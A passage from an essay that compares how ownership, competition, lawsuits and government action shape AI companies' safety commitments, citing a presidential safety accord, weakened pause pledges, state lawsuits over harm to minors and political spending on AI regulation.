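The six signatories' owners included a charity, a trust, several controlling founders and, at the chipmaker Nvidia, mostly institutions. They may all have accepted the same terms because signing committed nobody to delay anything, while refusing would have annoyed a president whose government buys AI and regulates exports. Their agreement could also mean that ownership hardly affects how much caution a company will agree to, but the first explanation is simpler. Microsoft did not sign, although its procedures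 already resemble much of the accord.

The same promise may also mean different things at different companies. An auditor could warn Meta's board committee that a model is unsafe, but the committee's members owe their seats to Zuckerberg. Anthropic's trustees could replace directors who ignored such a warning. An accord would depend less on who controls the board if it required auditors to report their findings to a regulator, as Meta's new auditor can, or to publish them.

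The government has begun to supplement the accord. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a new federal Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. The force asked for a report on AI risks in hacking, biology and loss of control over models, and put an official in charge of setting up an incident reporting system.

### Do competition and law matter more?

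Some evidence suggests that owners matter less than rivals and governments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to stop if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some now make stopping depend on what competitors do. The companies overseen by a trust and a charity thus retreated in similar ways to the two under founder control, and under the same pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) sees this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

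OpenAI is also accused of rushing a launch, although a charity controls it. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, are suing the company over his use of ChatGPT. They claim that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing to launch before a competitor. If a court accepts this claim, the charity's control will have failed to prevent a rushed launch.

Governments have changed companies' behaviour more directly than shareholders have. Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use after states sued, not after investors complained. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI over harm to minors, and Hashim and Irwin note that the states followed the model of an earlier case against Meta. Delaware law also requires boards to monitor risks that are critical to the business. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that verdicts against social media companies have made harm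 to users such a risk, so directors who ignore it may breach their duties, whoever owns the company.

A government can also act quickly. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, American officials restricted foreigners' access to its technology on national security grounds. Anthropic's trustees could not have ordered this restriction. NDTV reports that the officials lifted it on 30 June.

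But these five American developers compete in the same market and mostly face the same laws, and their scores still range from 0.65 to 2.66. Competition can explain why they all weakened their promises, but not why Anthropic tests its models so much more thoroughly than xAI does. Something inside the companies must matter too, whether that is ownership, founders' beliefs or the staff they attract.

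Lawsuits are also slow, and they work best when harm builds up over years. The states' case against Meta relied on internal research and witnesses who had seen the problem for a long time, and it took three years to settle. A catastrophic AI accident might leave no time to try again, and the company responsible might be unable to pay for the damage, as the theory predicts.

The owners of AI companies also try to influence the law. Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has campaigned against AI regulation. Dario Amodei, by contrast, has published an essay on what AI legislation should include, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Political spending has not settled the argument so far. Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while funds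 that support AI safety had become major spenders in the midterm elections.
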